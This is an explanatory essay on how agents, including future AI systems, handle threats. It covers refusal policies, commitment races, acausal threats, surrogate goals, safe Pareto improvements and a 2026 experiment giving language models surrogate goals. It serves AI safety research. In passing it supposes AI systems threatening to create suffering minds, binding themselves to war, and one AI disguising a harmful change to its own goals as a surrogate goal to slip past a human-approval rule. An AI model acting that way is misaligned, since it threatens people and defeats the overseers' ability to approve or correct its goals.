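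Updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning about their situation, refuse for a similar reason. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates the idea with a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays after heads, even though paying then only loses it $100.

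The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never face blackmail again. He thinks this person should obviously pay. People who refuse may get blackmailed less often, but that doesn't help someone already facing a blackmailer. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He also complains that the theory tells agents to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give, but doesn't explain how to calculate what would follow.

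Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should consider how often it will face blackmail. But he points out that the designer could build a causal agent so proud or vengeful that it would rather suffer than give in. In the example, the target would refuse even when certain the threat was real if its dislike of giving in counted for more than 90, on top of the 10 it would concede. Threateners that knew this would leave it alone, whatever decision theory it followed.

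For either kind of agent, the benefit of refusing depends on how much it reduces the number of threats. An executed threat is ten times as bad for the target as a concession, so refusing is better only if it makes threats less than a tenth as likely. Suppose threateners approach every target that would concede, and mistake one refuser in twenty for such a target. A refuser then loses 5 on average, and a target that concedes loses 10. If they mistake one refuser in five, a refuser loses 20 on average.

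If the threatened harm were 10,000 and the demand were still 10, refusing would be better than giving in only if it made threats less than a thousandth as likely. The worse the threatened harm, the better threateners must be at predicting refusal for the policy to protect the target.

### Giving in just rarely enough

Outright refusal is also wasteful when two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin describes a softer policy from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. The basic case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection leaves both with nothing.

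Suppose the players have 100 to divide and the responder considers 50 each fair. If the proposer demands 90, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. The proposer then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 50. At exactly 5/9, it would have no reason to prefer the fair division. For any excessive demand, the probability of acceptance must stay below the proposer's fair share divided by what it demands.

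| Proposer's demand | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Responder's average at the limit | Average amount destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 67% | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

A responder that refused all such demands would get nothing each time, and all 100 would be wasted. The softer policy gives proposers no more reason to make these demands than constant refusal does. It would have helped the two AIs that disagreed about how to divide 100 star systems. If failing to agree left both with nothing, the one that favoured an even split could have accepted the other's demand for 60 almost five times in six.

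The policy can let the agent give in more often if the aggressor loses more when a threat fails. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, each driver gets 2 from the fair outcome, and each loses 100 in a crash. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the aggressor worse off, on average, than if it had cooperated.

In the running example, the threatener loses only 2 when a threat fails, so the target can give in at most one time in six. If the threatener lost 0.02, the limit would be about one time in 500. Threats to create suffering minds may take very few resources to carry out, in which case the softer policy is almost the same as always refusing.

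A target that retaliated could give in more often without making threats profitable. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests committing to do half as much harm to an aggressor as the aggressor has done. If losses to the two sides are comparable, the threatener in the example would then lose 52 when a threat failed, and the target could give in up to 84 per cent of the time. But the target would need to be able to damage something the threatener cares about, and retaliation would add to the harm whenever a threat was carried out.

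The target's refusal also has to be final. Suppose a proposer demands 90 and, if refused, asks for 50. A responder that accepts the first demand five times in nine and the second every time leaves the proposer with about 72 on average. One participant in the discussion of Samin's post suggested rejecting opening demands, explaining the policy, and randomising only when responding to the other side's last offer. Another objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought. A responder that could never reopen negotiations would miss some good deals.

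The calculation requires knowing what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If the target knows nothing about this, Samin advises it to refuse outright.

### Threateners that have already committed

Refusal can deter only a threatener that takes the target's policy into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the other side chooses the best response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. The target doesn't adapt to the threatener because doing so would let the threatener exploit it, and the threatener can refuse to adapt for the same reason.

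Suppose the threatener in the running example expects most targets to give in, and commits to its threat before learning anything about its particular target. If this target never gives in, the threatener carries out the harm.

Samin holds that it shouldn't matter when the other side committed, because a target that lets the timing affect its decision gives others a reason to commit early. That is a good reason for the target to keep its policy, but it doesn't help a target whose threatener committed because it expected to face a different target.

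DiGiovanni doubts that agents will all reason in the same way, though they might avoid this if they did. Two agents that accept the same decision theory could still notice different evidence, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. Some might also enter high-stakes disputes before they are very good at bargaining. He still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, since more agents will accept them. He thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating the problem as solved.

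Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse a similar problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using the game of Chicken. Alice loses 1 if she swerves while her opponent drives straight, and 10 if they crash, the same proportions as in the running example. A normal opponent can predict her policy, and swerves if she would never swerve. A "crazy" opponent drives straight whatever her policy is. Alice should plan never to swerve if she thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that her opponent is crazy. Otherwise, she should plan to swerve when the opponent drives at her.

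The softer policy changes this threshold only slightly in the running example. A target that gives in one time in six loses an average of 85, instead of 100, to a threatener that threatens regardless. It does better than a target that always gives in if fewer than about 12 per cent of potential threateners threaten regardless.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans never to swerve, and is surprised when her opponent drives straight at her. She realises that the opponent may be crazy, and decides that she should have given this a 20 per cent chance from the start. Given that estimate, her plan was wrong and she should swerve. But a normal opponent that can predict this change of mind will also drive straight at her, to make her worry that it is crazy.

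Alice could protect herself from this trick by ignoring the new possibility, but she would then crash into any opponent that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that looks best given what it now understands and also avoid such exploitation. They think the agent should revise its policy and accept some exploitation. An unexpected threat could therefore be good evidence that a target with a policy of refusal should give in, and threateners would know that.

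Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to avoid going straight from a refusal to a fight. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers successive compromises. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, a side might next offer one worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98. Both sides lose a little with each step, so neither gains by making an excessive demand. They will still usually agree on an outcome better than war.

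DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive AI might refuse to take part. If it is confident that a peaceful AI would otherwise back down, it may fear that the peaceful AI will demand more once war is no longer likely. The peaceful AI could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the aggressive AI had refused.

### Agents that can only predict each other

Some threats might not require communication. Suppose two AIs are too far apart to exchange messages, but each can predict roughly what the other will do. One could decide to create suffering minds in its own galaxy unless it predicts that the other will make paperclips. This is called an acausal threat because neither AI physically affects the other's decision.

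The simulated paperclip maximiser in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes this kind of threat. It also demands that its targets let their species die out, because it predicts that they will then see making paperclips without dying out as a compromise and be more likely to agree to it.

Refusal should work well against distant agents, since a threatener gains nothing by threatening a target it predicts will refuse. But the threatener has to predict what that particular target will do. If it knows only that most civilisations of a certain kind give in, one civilisation's decision to refuse will hardly affect what the threatener does. A commenter on Soto's post notes that accurately simulating another agent requires a lot of information and computing power, and that an agent can deliberately make itself hard to predict. An agent that relies on deterrence should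 instead make its refusal as easy to predict as possible.

Whether updatelessness would end such threats is disputed. The optimistic view is that highly capable agents will be updateless and refuse threats, and will therefore not receive any. Soto replies that threateners can be updateless too. A threatener that starts out believing that most targets will give in may commit to its threat on that basis, and keep the commitment even after learning that this target won't. If the target started out believing that most threateners back down when refused, each follows the policy that looked best at the outset, and the threatener carries out the threat.

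In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated for illustration when he described such agents as scared of learning. His concern was how far agents should let what they learn affect their actions. A threatener that takes account of a target's refusal avoids pointless harm, but it also gives targets a reason to refuse.

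Soto argues that no rule for deciding which information to use is right for every agent, because the best choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent also can't solve the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards, because its decision would depend on what it had learned, so others could still influence it.

Greater intelligence may not help agents reach efficient agreements as much as one would expect. An AI that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Soto thought that bargaining may be similar, since more intelligent agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a larger share. He considered it unlikely (below 50 per cent) that most superintelligent agents would easily avoid commitment races, but thought that practical measures might greatly reduce the problem.

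Updatelessness helps when each side starts with accurate expectations about the other. If those expectations are wrong, it can make it more likely that threats are carried out, because neither side changes its policy.

### Which demands count as threats

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them. A participant in the discussion of Samin's post gave the example of a bank that tells a customer to pay the mortgage or lose the house. A customer who refused on principle would lose the house, because the bank would rather have it than an unpaid loan.

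Samin agreed that this isn't a threat, but he would count it as one if someone had given the bank that preference to extract concessions. A tenant should pay rent to a landlord who would otherwise let the flat to someone else, but not to an agent that has rewritten its goals so that it enjoys evicting people.

However, the two can look the same from outside. Another participant pointed out that everyone swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards them, so an aggressor has a reason to look like a boulder. Samin's answer is to swerve for natural boulders, but not for those that someone set rolling to make people swerve. A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* adds that if aggressors used this disguise often, people would become suspicious of all boulders. That would discourage the aggressors, but some people would fail to swerve for natural boulders.

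A threatener's wish to impress others also complicates the test. Samin thinks punishment meant only to deter crime would not work on sufficiently intelligent agents. A participant replied that a state still has a reason to punish an offender, because others are watching. If so, punishment may be in the state's interest even after deterrence has failed, and carrying out a threat may be in a criminal gang's interest for the same reason.

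Moral expectations can give a different answer. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a slave owner who beats his slave every day and offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does what he wants. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever comparison the recipient would prefer, which makes it a threat. A policy of refusal, however, is meant to avoid giving others a reason to create bad situations. If the owner would beat the slave anyway, refusing doesn't protect the slave.

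In bargaining, each side may think the other is the one making threats, as the two AIs with the star systems did. If they had followed a policy of refusing threats, both would have held out.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The best-known human example of such a policy is the refusal of some governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Several governments in continental Europe have reportedly paid ransoms, so the two policies can be compared to some extent.

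*Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. It estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013. This supports the idea that paying encourages further threats.

The evidence that refusal protects a country's own citizens is weaker. Brian Jenkins's RAND study, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), found little evidence that it does. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, examined 1,185 kidnappings of Westerners since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were taken. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, about four in five continental Europeans were freed, but only about one in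 four Americans.

On those figures, an American hostage was nearly four times as likely as a European one not to be freed. To make Americans safer overall, refusal would have had to cut their risk of being kidnapped by about three quarters. This leaves out the harm that terrorists do to other people with ransom money.

None of these studies is close to a controlled experiment. Governments often deny paying, families and employers may pay in secret, and it is hard to count how many citizens of each country kidnappers could have reached. The groups also differ from the threatener in the running example, since some gain publicity by killing a hostage. Kidnappers who seize any foreigner they can find may learn the hostage's nationality only afterwards, too late for a government's policy to deter them.

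## Redirecting threats to harmless targets

A policy of refusing to give in can discourage threats, but it doesn't reduce the harm when a threatener carries one out anyway. Another approach is to make failed threats harmless. The target adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it can accept losing, and defends it as firmly as it defends what it really cares about. Threateners can then threaten the surrogate goal, and nobody suffers if they carry out the threat.

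Caspar Oesterheld proposed redirecting threats to harmless targets in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she will be horrified but still alive.

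Humans can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems. Some people react to the burning of a flag or a holy book almost as if someone had harmed the country or religion itself, and Baumann mentions this as a possible human parallel, though he calls it debatable.

### What changes when a threat fails

Suppose the target in the running example has an AI agent bargain for it. Carrying out the harm of 100 would cost the threatener 2, so the target designs the agent to mind the threatener burning 2 of its own money exactly as much as it minds the harm. The threatener can now threaten to burn the money unless the agent pays 10.

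The agent still gives in four times in five, so the threatener expects 7.6 from either threat, but the two threats are very different for the target.

| | Threatener's gain | Target's loss | Part of the loss due to executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to cause the real harm | 7.6 | 28 | 20 |
| Threat to burn 2 | 7.6 | 8 | 0 |

If the threat is to create suffering minds, the surrogate threat could be to run the same computers for the same time on meaningless arithmetic. The threatener would use as much hardware and electricity, but no minds would suffer.

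The remaining loss of 8 consists of concessions. Surrogate goals don't stop extortion or prevent a malicious agent from gaining power through it. Baumann suggests combining them with other measures. For example, a target could refuse all threats, including those against its surrogate goal. If a threatener wrongly expected the target to give in and had committed itself to burning the money, the target would lose nothing.

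### Conditions for deflecting threats

The agent has to give in to surrogate threats as readily as to real ones, which is difficult because it may know that refusing a surrogate threat hurts nobody. If it gave in to only 70 per cent of surrogate threats, the threatener would expect 6.4 from them and go back to threatening the real harm. If it gave in to 90 per cent, the threatener would choose the surrogate, but the target would lose 9 on average instead of 8 and threats would become more profitable.

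The threatener must also lose about as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the real one. If the losses are exactly equal, the threatener has no reason to prefer either threat and may choose the real one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses making the loss from the surrogate threat slightly smaller. If the threatener had to burn only 1.9, it would expect 7.62 from the surrogate threat, a little more than from the real one.

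The target could instead have its agent give in slightly less often to real threats. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an incompetent threatener might overlook the surrogate goal. The agent would then respond differently to a real threat, perhaps in a way its owner didn't want.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If it makes them more attractive, the target will face more extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish the target for adopting the surrogate goal, and they would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about.

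The costs are hard to keep equal as circumstances change. Murder is illegal but making platinum spheres is not, and better mining technology could make the spheres cheaper. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that resembles the original goal, so that the same changes affect both. Meaningless arithmetic meets this condition fairly well as a substitute for simulated suffering, because the cost of computing affects both equally.

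The threatener may also know more than the target about what it would lose by carrying out a threat. Baumann (2019) models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*, including losses such as damage to the threatener's reputation. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target gives in and carries out the threat if it doesn't. Half of all threateners lose 1 by carrying out the real harm and the other half lose 3, while all of them lose 2 by carrying out the surrogate threat. If the target gives in 80 per cent of the time, the first group expects to gain 7.8 from real threats and 7.6 from surrogate ones, so it keeps making real threats.

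If the target reduced the amount to burn to 0.9, both groups would prefer the surrogate, but threats would become more attractive to the second group. Those threateners would profit if targets gave in more than about 8 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent.

Finally, the threatener has to believe that the target has adopted the surrogate goal. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to keep this secret, because telling people would invite threats to make one. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Developers could also build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start, and other AI systems might be able to verify the goal by inspecting or simulating that system. If Bob doesn't believe Alice, he threatens her life as before, and she is no worse off than if she had never changed her goals.

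### Side effects and combined threats

A surrogate goal could distract an agent from its real work, but Alice's sphere is so specific that she will almost never come across one by chance. She could go further and object to a sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. She would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult, as the case of the bank and the unpaid mortgage showed.

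Bob might also threaten to both kill Alice and make the sphere, to put more pressure on her. Baumann's remedy is for Alice to care more about larger spheres, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere instead.

It is harder for a surrogate goal to protect something that many people care about. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family, while a threat to make a sphere affects only her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life unless her relatives adopt the same surrogate goal. Threats to create suffering minds raise this problem on a large scale, because everyone who cares about suffering would have to settle on related surrogate goals, and some might gain by choosing a different one.

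Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could also give herself a desire to keep her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking surrogate threats seriously to serve the goals it already has.

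Baumann also considers surrogate goals whose frustration would be good by the target's original values. Alice might make herself dread an outcome she had hoped for, so that an executed threat would bring about what she originally wanted. He describes this version as especially brittle. It would be risky for an agent that couldn't reliably recognise threats, because the agent might work against its original goals even when nobody was threatening it.

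### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds without anyone having to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of expert strategists. A commission can demand the desert or not, and can either raise an army or send only the country's leader.

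An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission does better by raising an army, whatever the other does. Both therefore raise armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The table gives illustrative payoffs for Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order.

| | Both have armies | Both send only leaders | What the new instructions tell the commissions to assume |
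|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −100, −100 | 50, 50 | −100, −100 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Neither demands | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The parliaments can tell their commissions to send only the leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since otherwise one country could keep its army and invade. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, the leaders clash instead, and each country gets 50 rather than losing 100.

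Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The second assumption would fail if the commissions became bolder because they knew there would be no war. The parliaments could guard against this by paying them according to the last column of the table, so that a clash would be as bad for the commissions as a war.

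The countries could also agree to toss a coin for the desert, but they might not both want to. If each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will back down, each expects 80 from demanding the desert with an army and only 50 from a coin toss. Both would accept the new instructions, under which each expects 95, even though they disagree about who will back down.

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions, whereas a surrogate goal requires a change only in the agent being threatened. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another example in which changing one side may be enough. Two robots share a resource, and the one in charge of it restricts access because the other is tempted to steal. If the second robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the first no longer needs to restrict access.

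Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new options and agree on the outcome of each combination.

### Promises that others can check

In the Demand Game, each country has to know what the other's commission is trying to achieve, which is hard to observe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that rely on commitments other players can check afterwards from what happened. One type is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. For example, Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has sent an army, even if it can't see what Aliceland's commission wants.

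The players can also play a symbolic game and agree to act on its result. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken. Both players write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving at each other. They have already committed to actions and payments that produce the new payoffs below.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
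|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so they should choose as they would have in the original game. They are better off in almost every case, and never worse off.

The extra gains come from an option the second player would normally never choose, conceding completely. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 respectively.

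If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. This SPI makes crashes less likely but doesn't rule them out, which would be a serious limitation if a crash meant suffering on a cosmic scale.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing such payments makes SPIs larger and considerably more common in randomly generated games. In another of their methods, the players sell an outside party a contract that pays out according to the result of the symbolic game. In theory, this allows an SPI in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

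### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also keep their original strategies and agree on what to do if those fail. For example, they might simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedent of single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

A simulated war could help even when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the earlier example of such a disagreement, A expected 70 from war and B expected 50, so no division of the 100 could satisfy both. A simulated war would spare each side the 10 it loses by fighting, so A would expect 80 from it and B 60, and both would prefer it to a real one. This would work only if both sides trusted the simulation and the loser honoured the result.

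In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) work out how programs that read each other's code could make such agreements. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. The first user gets a payoff of 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the other user gets the reverse. Both get 1 from a third slot, and nothing if the assistants fail to agree.

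If each assistant expects the other to yield, both insist on their own user's favourite slot and there is no meeting. A renegotiation program avoids this in three steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of the improvement. Otherwise, it follows its original strategy.

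Here, both programs could propose the third slot whenever they would otherwise disagree. The assistants still make their original demands, so neither gives up its chance at its favourite slot.

But the programs might propose different improvements, which would repeat the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program accept a whole set of improvements, which can depend on what the other program accepts. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to pick an outcome from the overlap.

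They prove that, under certain assumptions, players will always be willing to use programs that leave each of them at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. In the meeting example, an assistant that fully concedes gets its user a payoff of 1, so both users are sure to get at least 1. The players have no reason to refuse, because each can limit its offers to outcomes that give the other no more than conceding would have, so the other gains nothing by holding out.

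In the running example, the threatener gets 0 if it fully concedes, and the target gets −10 if it fully concedes. After a refusal, the threatener could accept outcomes that leave the target with −10, and the target could accept outcomes that leave the threatener with 0. Both could therefore accept an outcome in which, for instance, the target destroys something it values at 10 and the threatener does no harm.

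The target's expected loss would then be 10, compared with 8 under a surrogate goal and 28 under neither. The threatener's expected gain would rise from 7.6 to 8. However, the threatener would no longer lose anything when a threat failed, so it would profit from making threats if there were any chance that the target would give in, whereas before it needed a chance above one in six. With a surrogate goal, it still has to burn 2 whenever a threat fails.

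The guarantee is also weak when two agents are dividing something. If an agent that fully conceded would get none of it, the guarantee rules out a war that is worse than getting nothing, but it doesn't ensure that the agents divide anything.

### What the improvement is measured against

DiGiovanni describes a gap that Oesterheld found in the justification for SPIs. An SPI makes everyone better off than they would have been under their original strategies. But this alone doesn't show that the agents should use it, since another strategy might be even better.

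In the running example, a surrogate goal reduces the target's expected loss to 8. But a policy of refusing threats would reduce it to 5 without a surrogate goal, if threateners mistook only one refuser in twenty for a target that would concede.

One reply is to look for SPIs that improve on any strategy, as renegotiation programs are meant to do. A target that prefers to refuse threats can then do so and still use an SPI to limit the harm when refusal fails. Another reply, which Oesterheld has discussed, is to separate the two decisions, so that an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and only then decides how to respond to threats.

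### Demanding more because conflict is cheap

An agent that expects an SPI to make conflict harmless may demand more, just as people with insurance may take less care to avoid accidents.

The two agents each commit to taking either 60 or 40 out of 100. When a clash means a war in which each loses 100, they clash in only 0.44 per cent of meetings and get 49.3 each on average. If they agree to replace war with a settlement that gives each of them 30, and their demands stay the same, their average rises to 49.9.

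With the settlement in place, demanding 60 is less risky. In the new equilibrium, each agent demands 60 half the time, they clash in a quarter of meetings, and their average payoff falls to 45. Both are worse off than when a clash meant war. The settlement may still be worthwhile if war would have caused vast suffering to others, but each agent now has a reason to reject it.

DiGiovanni expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and describes two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

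An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it expects most others to use SPIs and therefore demands 60 from everyone. It meets the first condition because its demand is the same whether or not a particular opponent takes part. But it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 from an opponent it knew would not take part. Its higher demand could then lead to a real war with an agent that doesn't use SPIs.

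It is still unclear which condition agents would insist on. The second condition may require an agent to adopt its surrogate goal before it decides how to bargain. An agent that already has the surrogate goal does not want it thwarted, so it has a reason to bargain carefully. If it sets its demands before adopting the goal, it can be reckless, because it knows that any threat will later be harmless to it.

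The guarantee for renegotiation programs similarly requires players to be certain that others won't bargain harder against them for being willing to renegotiate. This might not hold if an agent that never uses SPIs can tell which agents do, and treats them as easier to exploit. DiGiovanni also notes that the programs used to prove the guarantee offer the fallback even to opponents that bargain more aggressively, so those opponents have little to lose. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this flaw, though the proof still needs checking.

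The proof also assumes that the programs are chosen independently and that each agent can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. DiGiovanni thinks the main argument may hold without independent choices, but it is not yet clear what happens if one side moves first. Surrogate goals might not need the second assumption, because an agent may only have to show what its AI system now cares about.

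### Choices that could rule out SPIs

Agents that can use SPIs have a strong reason to do so, and DiGiovanni thinks they probably will. He sees a reason to work on SPIs now, even though highly capable AI systems could discover the idea for themselves, because early AI systems or their developers could accidentally make SPIs impossible before anyone considers them.

An AI system might hastily bind itself to start a war whenever another agent rejects its demand, without making an exception for a simulated war or a surrogate threat. If it discovered these alternatives later, its commitment would prevent it from using them. Commitment races create this risk because an agent that commits early to get a better deal may also rule out ways to make a failed negotiation less harmful.

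Sensible safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, to prevent it from acquiring dangerous ones. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't possibly consult a human. The exception would have to be narrow, since an AI system might otherwise describe a harmful change to its goals as a surrogate goal.

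The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to develop a checklist of choices that could rule out SPIs, and to test whether current models recommend such choices. DiGiovanni acknowledges that trying to prevent these mistakes could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have made SPIs possible.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiment on surrogate goals in April 2026. They tested whether language models could learn to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may give different results.

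The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they selected and corrected by hand. In one, a restaurant owner named David refuses to buy a listing in a fraudulent company's business directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

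The models could give in or refuse. For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. They tested the models only as targets, so no agent had to decide which kind of threat to make.

In early trials, some models hardly ever gave in to any threat. This would have made the task trivial, because a model that refuses everything treats real and surrogate threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones. The researchers suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in training. In ordinary text, someone who threatens to bake extremely salty bread probably has a reason to think the other person would mind.

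To get more varied and sensible behaviour, the researchers added instructions on how to respond to threats, including not to give in to pointless ones. The results therefore come from models that had received this guidance. The researchers compared four methods:

- Prompting: the model received an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to real ones.
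- A three-step procedure: the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as a real threat, and then responded to the rewritten version in a separate conversation.
- The three-step procedure with further training: this was the same, except that the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

In the last step of the three-step procedure, the conversation contains only what looks like a real threat and doesn't mention surrogate goals. The model therefore can't refuse more often on the grounds that no real harm would follow.

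Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to real threats most closely. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and prompting did much worse. The exception was GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats in the three-step procedure and produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, too few for a fair comparison.

Even a small error can lead the threatener to choose the real threat. Suppose an agent gave in to 77 per cent of surrogate threats and 80 per cent of real ones. The threatener in the running example would expect 7.24 from the surrogate threat and 7.6 from the real one, so it would choose the real one. To make the surrogate threat as attractive, the agent would have to reduce the amount to burn from 2 to about 0.4. If the agent gave in to fewer than 76 per cent of surrogate threats, even reducing the amount to zero would not be enough.

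Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from GPT-4, the more capable model. For this task, preserving the model's own behaviour was more useful than copying better reasoning.

The researchers also checked whether the methods affected behaviour when nobody was making threats. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money would burn for some other reason and a model could prevent it. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't.

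Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats, and they had little or no effect on scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The effects of prompting on both varied from model to model. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of the standard tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not affect GPT-4 in this way.

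## An agent that wants others to be worse off

Refusing threats and redirecting them both work best against a threatener that gains nothing from the harm itself. A spiteful agent, unlike such a threatener, has reason to threaten a target that will refuse and to prefer real harm to burning some money.

### A weight on the other side's losses

A simple model of spite adds part of the other side's loss to the agent's own payoff:

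value to the agent = its own payoff + *s* × the other side's loss

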